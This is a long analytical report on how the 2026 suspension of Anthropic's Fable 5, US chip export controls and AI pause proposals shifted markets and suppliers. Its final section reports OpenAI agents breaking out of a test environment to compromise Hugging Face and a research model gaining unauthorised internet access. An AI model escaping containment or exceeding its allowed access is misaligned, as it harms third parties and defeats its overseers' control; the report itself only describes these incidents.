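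The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that Italian analysts used AI less during the block, as measured by software that detects AI-written text. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Public holidays wouldn't explain that pattern, though they might explain a few missing forecasts. Some professionals evidently went without ChatGPT rather than try to get round the block. The abstract of this version focuses on analysts and trading and no longer mentions the 8.7% loss.

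### Share prices after the order against Fable 5

Anthropic was still a private company on 12 June 2026, though it had filed a confidential prospectus for a stock market listing earlier that month. The closest thing to a share price was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that let traders bet on Anthropic's value. Malwa reports in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown of Fable* that the contract fell 3.7% to about $1,627 after the order. It had traded above $1,800 after Fable 5's launch, so more of the decline came before the order than after it.

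A 3.7% fall from Anthropic's last valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion, some 180 times the roughly $200 million of Fable 5 revenue that the suspension put at risk. If the price was meaningful, traders were much more worried about future restrictions than about sales in June. But they had only $8.6 million in open positions, so a few sellers could have moved the price. The Miami Herald called it the only trade that could show a direct impact, and a rounding error beside the trillions invested in AI.

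The clearest winner was Zhipu, the Hong Kong-listed developer of GLM-5.2. Its shares closed at HK$1,097 on Friday 12 June, before the order. On Monday they rose by as much as 48% and closed up about 33%, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump as Wall Street bets China AI fills the Anthropic* (2026). NDTV gives a price of around HK$1,461. At that price, Zhipu was worth roughly HK$160 billion ($20 billion) more than on Friday.

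Zhipu could not have earned close to $20 billion from 19 days without Fable 5. Investors may have expected foreign customers to turn away from American models for years, but they also had other news to react to that day. JPMorgan raised its target for Zhipu's share price from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Bank of America recommended buying the shares, with a target of HK$1,250. The order was only part of the banks' case, because they argued that American models were becoming more expensive as well as harder to obtain. Zhipu also announced that day that it would release GLM-5.2 without usage restrictions. By the close, the shares had passed both banks' targets.

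MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, is a rough comparison for Zhipu. It should also have gained from any general move away from American suppliers, but Quartz (2026) reports that its shares rose only 7.4%. JPMorgan had downgraded MiniMax that day, which probably limited the gain. Even so, the large difference suggests that much of Zhipu's rise came from news about Zhipu itself.

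Both stocks were also unusually volatile. Each had lost about half its value in the two weeks before the order, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), so some of Monday's rise may have been a rebound.

American shares rose too, after the United States and Iran reached a tentative agreement to get oil flowing again. The S&P 500 gained 1.7% and the Nasdaq 3.1%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/15/2026* (2026) notes that AI stocks also rallied. If the order had reduced the value of American AI firms by 1%, gains from the oil news could easily have hidden the loss.

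It is hard to tell from share prices how investors thought the suspension would affect Anthropic's closest American rivals. OpenAI was private, and Google's AI business is part of Alphabet, which was worth about $4.3 trillion. Even if investors had thought the suspension was worth $10 billion to Google, Alphabet's shares would have risen by only about 0.2%.

A week later, on 22 June, John Jumper, a Nobel Prize winner at Google's AI laboratory, said he was leaving for Anthropic (Reuters, *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow*, 2026). Alphabet's shares closed down 5.2% on the news, although worries about AI spending also hurt it and other large technology companies. The memory-chip maker Micron rose 6.8% the same day after announcing an agreement with Anthropic (Couto, *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps*, 2026). Anthropic could evidently still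 attract a leading scientist and a major supplier while its best model was switched off.

Fable 5's return on 1 July is hard to use as a second test of whether the order raised Zhipu's value. If the order had raised it, lifting the order should have lowered it again. But the lock-up agreements that stopped some early investors from selling Zhipu and MiniMax shares were due to expire in early July, so a fall at that time could have come from those investors selling rather than from Fable 5's return.

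### What happened when rivals released new models

The release of a strong new model is the reverse of a suspension, because it gives customers one more option instead of one fewer. Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The American market fell by almost the same amount each time, but the largest losses were in different parts of the market.

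| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and Taboga argues that this led investors to expect AI companies to need fewer chips. Kimi K3 performed close to the leading American models and wasn't especially cheap, so to investors it mainly meant another competitor. Zhipu and MiniMax depended on selling similar models. Alibaba also develops AI models, but it has many other businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

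This explanation is reasonable, but a lot of other news came out in both periods, and the choice of dates also affects the result. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but Taboga starts measuring on 24 January because market commentary places the reaction then. A researcher who picks the days on which prices moved will almost always find a reaction. Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls.

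If Taboga's reading of Kimi K3 is right, Zhipu's gain in June was fragile. A 25% fall cancels a 33% rise, and Zhipu lost 35% in two days. Investors who bought Zhipu because they expected demand for Chinese open-weight models to grow could have been right and still lost money, because another Chinese developer was about to compete for that demand.

### Forecasts for Anthropic and what followed

*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, directly estimated the damage to Anthropic's prospects. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. FutureSearch had forecast Anthropic's finances before the suspension. It repeated the forecast on 18 June and updated part of it when the government lifted the order.

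| Forecast | Before the suspension | 18 June | After the order ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median IPO date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Late end of the range for the IPO | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 | |
| Median market value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion | Due February 2027 |
| Low end of the range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion | |
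| Median date for Fable 5's return | Not asked | 22 July | | 1 July |

FutureSearch barely changed its central forecasts but became more worried about bad outcomes. It expected Anthropic to have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product. Regulators might then take longer to review the prospectus, and buyers might pay less for the shares. When the order ended, FutureSearch reversed about three-quarters of its cut to the low-end valuation. It kept the rest because the government had shown that it could restrict a model.

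Some of the changes had causes other than the suspension. The median valuation rose because the rocket company SpaceX went public at a very high price on the day of the order. The first forecast also put the price of Anthropic's top model at $25 per million output tokens, half what Fable 5 cost, so it evidently didn't include Fable 5's launch. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the launch and the suspension.

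Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, about a month earlier than either of the first two forecasts, so the suspension didn't prevent the listing. But one IPO can't show whether FutureSearch was right to raise its estimate of the risk of a long delay, because that risk could have risen even though no long delay occurred.

Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of what the suspension cost. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion from July to September, up about 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown about 144%. The suspension doesn't easily explain this slowdown, because it took place almost entirely in the second quarter. The growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

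Customers who left in June could still have reduced revenue later, but the slowdown has other likely causes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone in July, and businesses were reluctant to pay Fable 5's price. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

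### Whether money moved or risk rose

If investors expected only that Anthropic's customers would go elsewhere, Anthropic's value should have fallen and OpenAI's should have risen. If they concluded that the government might restrict any American developer, both should have fallen and foreign developers should have gained. Zhipu's rise fits both explanations. OpenAI's price over the weekend after the order would best distinguish them, though it would be unreliable if the market were as thin as the one for Anthropic's contract.

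Financial journalists mostly saw a risk beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) described the order as a warning to AI investors generally. The government's limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later supported that reading by showing that OpenAI was vulnerable too. A general rise in risk is therefore more plausible than a transfer of value from Anthropic to its American rivals. The rise was probably small or short-lived, since American AI stocks rallied on the first trading day and Anthropic still went public in November. The GDPR, by contrast, was permanent, and venture investment in Europe fell relative to the United States after it took effect.

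Zhipu had the best opportunity to raise money from a higher share price. Before the order, it had announced plans to sell shares in Shanghai, between 9.1 million and 38.8 million of them according to NDTV. If Zhipu could have sold them at Monday's Hong Kong price instead of Friday's, it would have raised an extra HK$3 billion to HK$14 billion (about $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion), enough to buy a lot of computing power. But Zhipu still needed regulatory approval for the sale, and its shares fell 35% in the week Kimi K3 came out.

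## Whether long cut-offs create new suppliers in China

Investors who bought Zhipu's shares in June 2026 were partly betting that customers would pay to avoid depending on American AI. Chinese buyers of AI chips have faced a similar choice since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of the most advanced chips. Their behaviour is the best available evidence of what customers do when they expect supply to stay uncertain for years, but it is hard to interpret because the Chinese government has also been pushing them towards local chips.

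### How an unreliable supplier creates a competitor

Suppose a Chinese company is planning a data centre. Chips from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the world market, would cost $100 million. Local chips that do the same work would cost $130 million, including the engineers needed to adapt the software. If the company relies on Nvidia and then loses access, it will lose $200 million of business. It should buy the local chips if

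chance of a cut-off × $200 million > $30 million,

which means a chance above 15%.

If the company thinks the chance of a cut-off is 25%, it buys local chips. The local chipmaker spends the revenue on a better design, while its customers' engineers find faults in the chips and write software for them. A few years later, the local chips cost only $10 million more than Nvidia's, so a 5% chance of a cut-off is enough for the company to prefer them. If the United States now relaxes its rules and the chance falls to 10%, the company still buys local chips. It would have gone back to Nvidia if the rules had been relaxed before the local chips improved.

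Each order makes the local chip better for everyone, but a buyer thinking only of its own costs ignores that benefit and may wait for others to go first. A government can solve this by subsidising local chips or by telling companies to buy them.

The American government wanted to slow China down. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The controls could achieve that even if Nvidia lost all its Chinese customers, as long as the replacement chips were worse or scarcer. This is why the United States also restricted the machines that make chips. Another CSIS paper, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues that the controls limit China's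 access to frontier technology in the short term but make its push for independence more urgent.

### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | Change in US rules | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on the most advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips, equipment and countries covered | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
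| May 2025 | Government drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip limits | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to companies that listed firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Government will consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
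| November 2026 | Licence required for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The H20 ban lasted about three months. Nvidia had warned that the ban could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and related commitments. The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that the United States suspended the rule in a deal under which China suspended some of its controls on rare earths. A buyer could reasonably conclude that its supply of chips depended on trade talks that had little to do with the buyer.

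Even the looser rules require testing by an independent American laboratory and proof that American customers have enough chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An exporter must also show that the total processing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A Chinese buyer could therefore lose a licensed order if the exporter's American sales fell.

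The latest change deals with circumvention. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. Companies were unsure whether this still applied after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, until officials confirmed in May 2026 that it did (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). But a Chinese developer could keep using the American product remotely by renting time on chips owned by someone else in, say, Malaysia, much as an Italian could use a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

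The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Chinese developers had less reason to put up with local chips while they could easily rent computing abroad, so closing that route should push more of them towards Chinese chipmakers.

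### Nvidia's losses and Huawei's gains

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Huang has argued for more exports, and a high starting figure helps his case. The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025, roughly equal to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company.

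Nvidia had 34% of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

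Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 chips, which implies a drop of about 530,000 from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, about half of Nvidia's drop. Other Chinese firms grew too, and nine of the 11 that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before. But these figures count chips, which differ in price and power, so Huawei may have replaced much more or much less than half of Nvidia's lost business.

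Bernstein forecast in 2026 that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% for the year and Huawei's would reach about 50%. By IDC's count, the Nvidia forecast is almost impossible if both firms measure chips shipped. Even if Nvidia sold nothing from July to December, the 678,000 chips it sold in the first half would be 8% of the year's market only if Chinese buyers took 8.5 million chips, and they took only about 2 million in the first half. Bernstein may be measuring sales in money or leaving out some older chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). By IDC's figures, they weren't in the first half of the year, but they could have been by the autumn.

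### China's own restrictions on Nvidia

American rules explain only part of Nvidia's decline. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) also points to Beijing's promotion of local chips and to the approval Chinese companies need to import Nvidia's. Soon after the United States agreed to license the H20 in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security risks in the chip.

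The same thing happened with the H200, with a bigger effect. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chip in the same month that Washington cleared it for sale. The American terms required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia's chips only for their operations abroad, so no purchase could satisfy both governments. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, so most of the chips in IDC's count were presumably other models.

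China's restriction thus caused Nvidia's missing H200 sales in early 2026, when the United States was willing to allow them. But the Chinese government might not have given up such a good chip if it had trusted the supply. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an opinion article, notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even after the United States eased its rules. This is what we would expect from the data-centre example, with the government deciding instead of the buyer. However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and would probably have promoted Huawei's chips to some extent anyway.

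The shortage of chips makes it harder still to attribute Huawei's growth to the restrictions. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, its sales this year depend on its factories and suppliers, and an additional Nvidia chip on the market might not take any customers from it. The restrictions would matter more for its future, because a chipmaker confident of selling everything it makes can invest in a larger factory.

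### What American sellers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024) provides the best evidence of how sellers and buyers respond to export controls. It studies what happened when the Commerce Department put Chinese organisations on its lists of restricted customers. American firms need a licence to sell to anyone on the main list, the Entity List, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

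The researchers used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied each listed customer. They followed these suppliers for three years before and after the listing and used difference-in-differences to compare them with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers. This comparison controls for tariffs and other events that affected all exporters to China.

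Suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the level expected from the rest of the market, mostly in the first few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their staff by 6.6%, while their investment in buildings and equipment didn't change significantly.

The suppliers had also cut more ties than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would be listed later or would resell products to companies already listed. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 order was similarly broad.

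The suppliers found no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost. The listed Chinese companies did better at replacing lost suppliers. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American firms that already supplied them also earned more after the listings. For example, Chinese buyers bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, until the Netherlands restricted those sales too.

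A count of suppliers doesn't measure their quality. A company that replaces an American chip designer with two small Chinese ones has more suppliers but may have a worse chip. The share-price study also covers listings from 2010 to 2022, so most of it predates the controls on AI chips.

### Sales that went to other countries

The argument about China's chip industry usually leaves out the gain for firms outside the United States and China. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data to study American controls on particular chip products. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose.

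*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models what would happen if American chip firms lost all their trade with China at once. ITIF, which published the study, wants fewer controls.

| Firms based in | Change in sales in the first year | Share of the American loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −$77 billion | |
| South Korea | +$21 billion | 27% |
| European Union | +$15 billion | 19% |
| Taiwan | +$14 billion | 18% |
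| Japan | +$12 billion | 16% |
| Mainland China | +$9 billion | 12% |

The last column works like a diversion ratio. In this model, Chinese firms gain only about an eighth of what American firms lose, because other countries already make many of the same chips. The estimate covers all kinds of chips over one year and assumes that allied governments don't join the restrictions. For advanced AI chips, China has had few foreign alternatives to American designs, which helps explain why Huawei gained so much in that market.

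Supporters of the controls accept that American firms lose sales. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate paper that replies to Macchiavelli, argues that these firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the greatest danger is that a foreign firm sells China what American firms can't, because China would then reach the frontier sooner and later sell its own products abroad. The argument supports controls that allies share, but Bonnet and colleagues' results suggest that allies were slow to adopt the controls on equipment.

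### Chinese research after a cut-off

If buyers respond to export controls by paying for alternatives, the controls should lead Chinese firms to do more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this using a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods officials removed.

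Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%. Suppliers in other countries therefore replaced some of the American goods but far from all. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, but their sales fell by 3.4%.

Chinese firms that made the restricted goods applied for 361% more patents related to those goods. The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 2 patents a year for every 100 firms to about 9. The estimate may also be too high. The researchers had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they assumed the 2014 suppliers had been suppliers all along. A firm that developed a good substitute in 2010 would have been more likely to win customers by 2014, and so to be in the sample.

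The rise in patents was fairly robust in a comparison of matched firms, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A patent also doesn't guarantee a product that customers want. The study ends in 2013, so it doesn't show whether the extra research later produced competitive suppliers.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, whose patents fell in number and quality compared with those of similar firms. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and companies that already had many patents lost less.

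The two results are compatible if cutting off goods and cutting off people have different effects. A firm that can't import a component may try to invent a replacement, whereas one that loses its American research partners has fewer people to invent with. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that suppliers benefited. But several other studies have found that companies on the Entity List increased their research, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American firms filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the affected fields, as one would expect if they no longer planned to sell much there.

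### Chinese companies that shrank

A restricted company can do more research and still be worse off. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. Revenue fell by an average of 58% over the five years after listing, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. Measures of whether a company could pay its debts didn't change significantly.

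These figures come from calculations in logarithms. If the researchers read the results directly as percentages, as economists often do when effects are small, the real losses would be 44% rather than 58%, and 56% rather than 82%, which is still severe. The sample leaves out companies with fewer than three years of accounts after listing, so it may miss some that closed.

The average company in the study had about 640 employees before it was listed, while Huawei has more than 200,000. Huawei was listed in 2019 and has since become Nvidia's main competitor in China. Unlike most listed companies, it could draw on government support, a huge domestic market and industry partners. The journal American Affairs describes it as the centre of a network of roughly 2,000 companies in the chip industry.

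Albertson and colleagues' results suggest that restricted buyers can't simply switch suppliers and carry on. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies kept about the same number of suppliers, but if their revenue fell by around half, the replacements were evidently not good enough or came too late. The Chinese firms that gain from a cut-off are mostly those that sell the missing product, while the companies that have to buy it from them often lose.

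### Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic

American companies have also withdrawn AI services from Chinese customers. OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many developers there used them, often through servers abroad. In June 2024 OpenAI told these developers that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were advertising free tokens and help moving software to their models.

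In September 2025, Anthropic, which already excluded customers in China, went further and excluded majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese-owned games company in Singapore, for example, could no longer use Claude. Zhipu again offered free tokens to customers who switched.

There is little public evidence of who won these customers. Chinese developers made them offers, but the offers don't show how many customers accepted. Chinese developers had also cut their prices sharply in May 2024, a month before OpenAI's announcement, so any growth that summer could have come from the lower prices. Some customers could also keep using OpenAI's models, because Microsoft said it would continue to offer them to eligible Chinese customers through its Azure cloud service. That made Azure an obvious choice for large companies.

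Many Chinese companies already used local models because of Chinese law. A company has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public, and by mid-2024 the authorities had approved only Chinese models. OpenAI's withdrawal therefore mattered mainly to developers who used its models for internal work or for products they sold abroad.

The best indication of the size of Anthropic's exclusion is an Anthropic executive's statement to the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Rivals would have received less. If customers who spent $200 million a year on Claude all moved to a Chinese model that cost a fifth as much, and used it just as heavily, the Chinese developer would earn $40 million. Some customers would have gone to OpenAI or Google instead, because Anthropic was the first large American developer to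 exclude customers based on who owned them, and its rule didn't bind the others.

These withdrawals probably redirected customers to existing suppliers more than they created new ones. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were all already selling models before July 2024. Losing access to models is also easier to survive than losing access to chips, because a company with enough hardware can download an open-weight model in hours, while a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

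### More local chips, but still too few

Critics of the controls argue that delaying China does not guarantee staying ahead of it. The article in Tech Policy Press predicts that a self-sufficient Chinese industry would be a stronger competitor in the long run, and notes that Chinese AI models have kept improving. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the first controls (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026)). Analysts cited by the Associated Press say Huawei's newest Ascend chips are roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures.

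But the H800 was an American chip. DeepSeek could use it because the first controls left a gap, which the United States closed in October 2023, so its success isn't evidence that Chinese chips had replaced Nvidia's. And a comparable chip is of limited use if Huawei can't make enough of it. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reports that China's production of advanced chips remains constrained, largely because its factories can't get ASML's best machines.

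Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, doubts that the controls caused much of China's progress. It compares chipmaking equipment with the simpler equipment for making solar cells, and concludes that China's success differed between the two mainly because of how hard the technology is. It also notes that Tesla's factory in China helped local electric-car suppliers grow. Chinese suppliers can therefore benefit when a foreign company stays as well as when one leaves, and letting Nvidia sell freely might have strengthened Chinese firms in other ways.

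Moonshot AI's pause in subscriptions was one sign that Chinese AI developers still lack computing power. According to unnamed sources in a November 2026 report by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases once a year. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average if each new model were as good on release as it would otherwise have been, and more if the shortage also made its models worse.

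Tech Policy Press, by contrast, claims that much of China's computing power is unused. Both accounts could be true, since the idle chips may be too old, too scattered or too hard to program for training a leading model. A developer willing to wait a year between releases evidently can't just rent them.

The same controls have therefore helped Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI developers. Nvidia has lost ground to Huawei in China, while the chip shortage holds back Moonshot and other Chinese developers, which helps their American competitors. The chipmakers' growth may eventually end the shortage, but Moonshot needs chips now for its next model.

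### Why expected duration matters most

A firm that is deciding whether to develop a substitute has to think about the market it will find when the substitute is ready. Imagine a Chinese chipmaker that would need three years and $1 billion to design a new AI chip. Once on sale, the chip would earn $600 million in a year when customers can't buy from Nvidia and $100 million in a year when they can. It would be out of date after five years. If x is the number of those years without Nvidia, the chipmaker covers its costs when

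600x + 100(5 − x) ≥ 1,000,

which means x must be at least 1. It should develop the chip only if it expects Nvidia to be absent for at least one of the five years.

The chipmaker's decision depends on whether it expects bans once its chip is ready, not on how long today's ban lasts. It earns nothing extra from a two-year ban that then ends for good, because the chip isn't ready until the third year. A three-month ban can be enough to justify building the chip if it convinces the chipmaker that more will follow. The H20 ban was short, but it came after two rounds of tighter rules and applied to a chip Nvidia had designed specifically to comply with them. Chinese buyers therefore had good reason to think that the next change could restrict any American chip.

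Customers make a similar calculation. If they think there is a 20% chance each year of permanently losing a supplier, they have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of still having it after five years by that estimate. They should plan to replace it even if it has never been unavailable for more than a few weeks. The 19 days without Fable 5 could lead customers to pay for a lasting alternative, but only if they expect more orders like the one that restricted it.

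Beijing's policy gives Chinese chipmakers more certainty than Washington's. The United States reversed its policy three times in 2025, and each reversal could have brought Nvidia back. China blocked the H200 when Washington was ready to allow it, which showed Chinese chipmakers that they might keep their customers even if the American controls ended.

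## What the evidence implies for proposals to pause AI

The restrictions described so far took a product or a component away from customers. Most proposals to pause AI would stop developers from building more powerful models but let customers keep using the current ones. Few people would need to switch at first, so a pause would affect market position mainly by changing how far ahead some developers are technically. Market position is only one consideration in deciding whether to pause, along with the risks of AI and the benefits a pause would delay.

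### From a six-month halt to agreed limits

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced a pause.

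On 4 June 2026, eight days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic's main worry was AI that fully automates its own development. Anthropic indicated that it wouldn't pause alone. It thought developers worldwide would have to coordinate a slowdown, or the "least cautious" would catch up.

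That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, agreed within days that development should slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei still opposes a complete stop. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

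On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common cap that developers would not exceed until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

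They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss because they measure it during pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. A lower loss is better, so a cap on ability would set a minimum loss.

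Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the measure misses what models learn in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

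Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. He suggests also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. (Pachocki had allowed for other measures besides loss.)

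Who gains from a pause depends partly on what it limits. A cap on pretraining loss would hold back a firm whose strength is pretraining, while a competitor better at reinforcement learning could keep improving.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI has paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company did so because its agents had broken out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported that the pause would last two weeks and cover only some reinforcement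 learning.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Even if OpenAI had made no progress during either pause, it would have lost only about 25 days.

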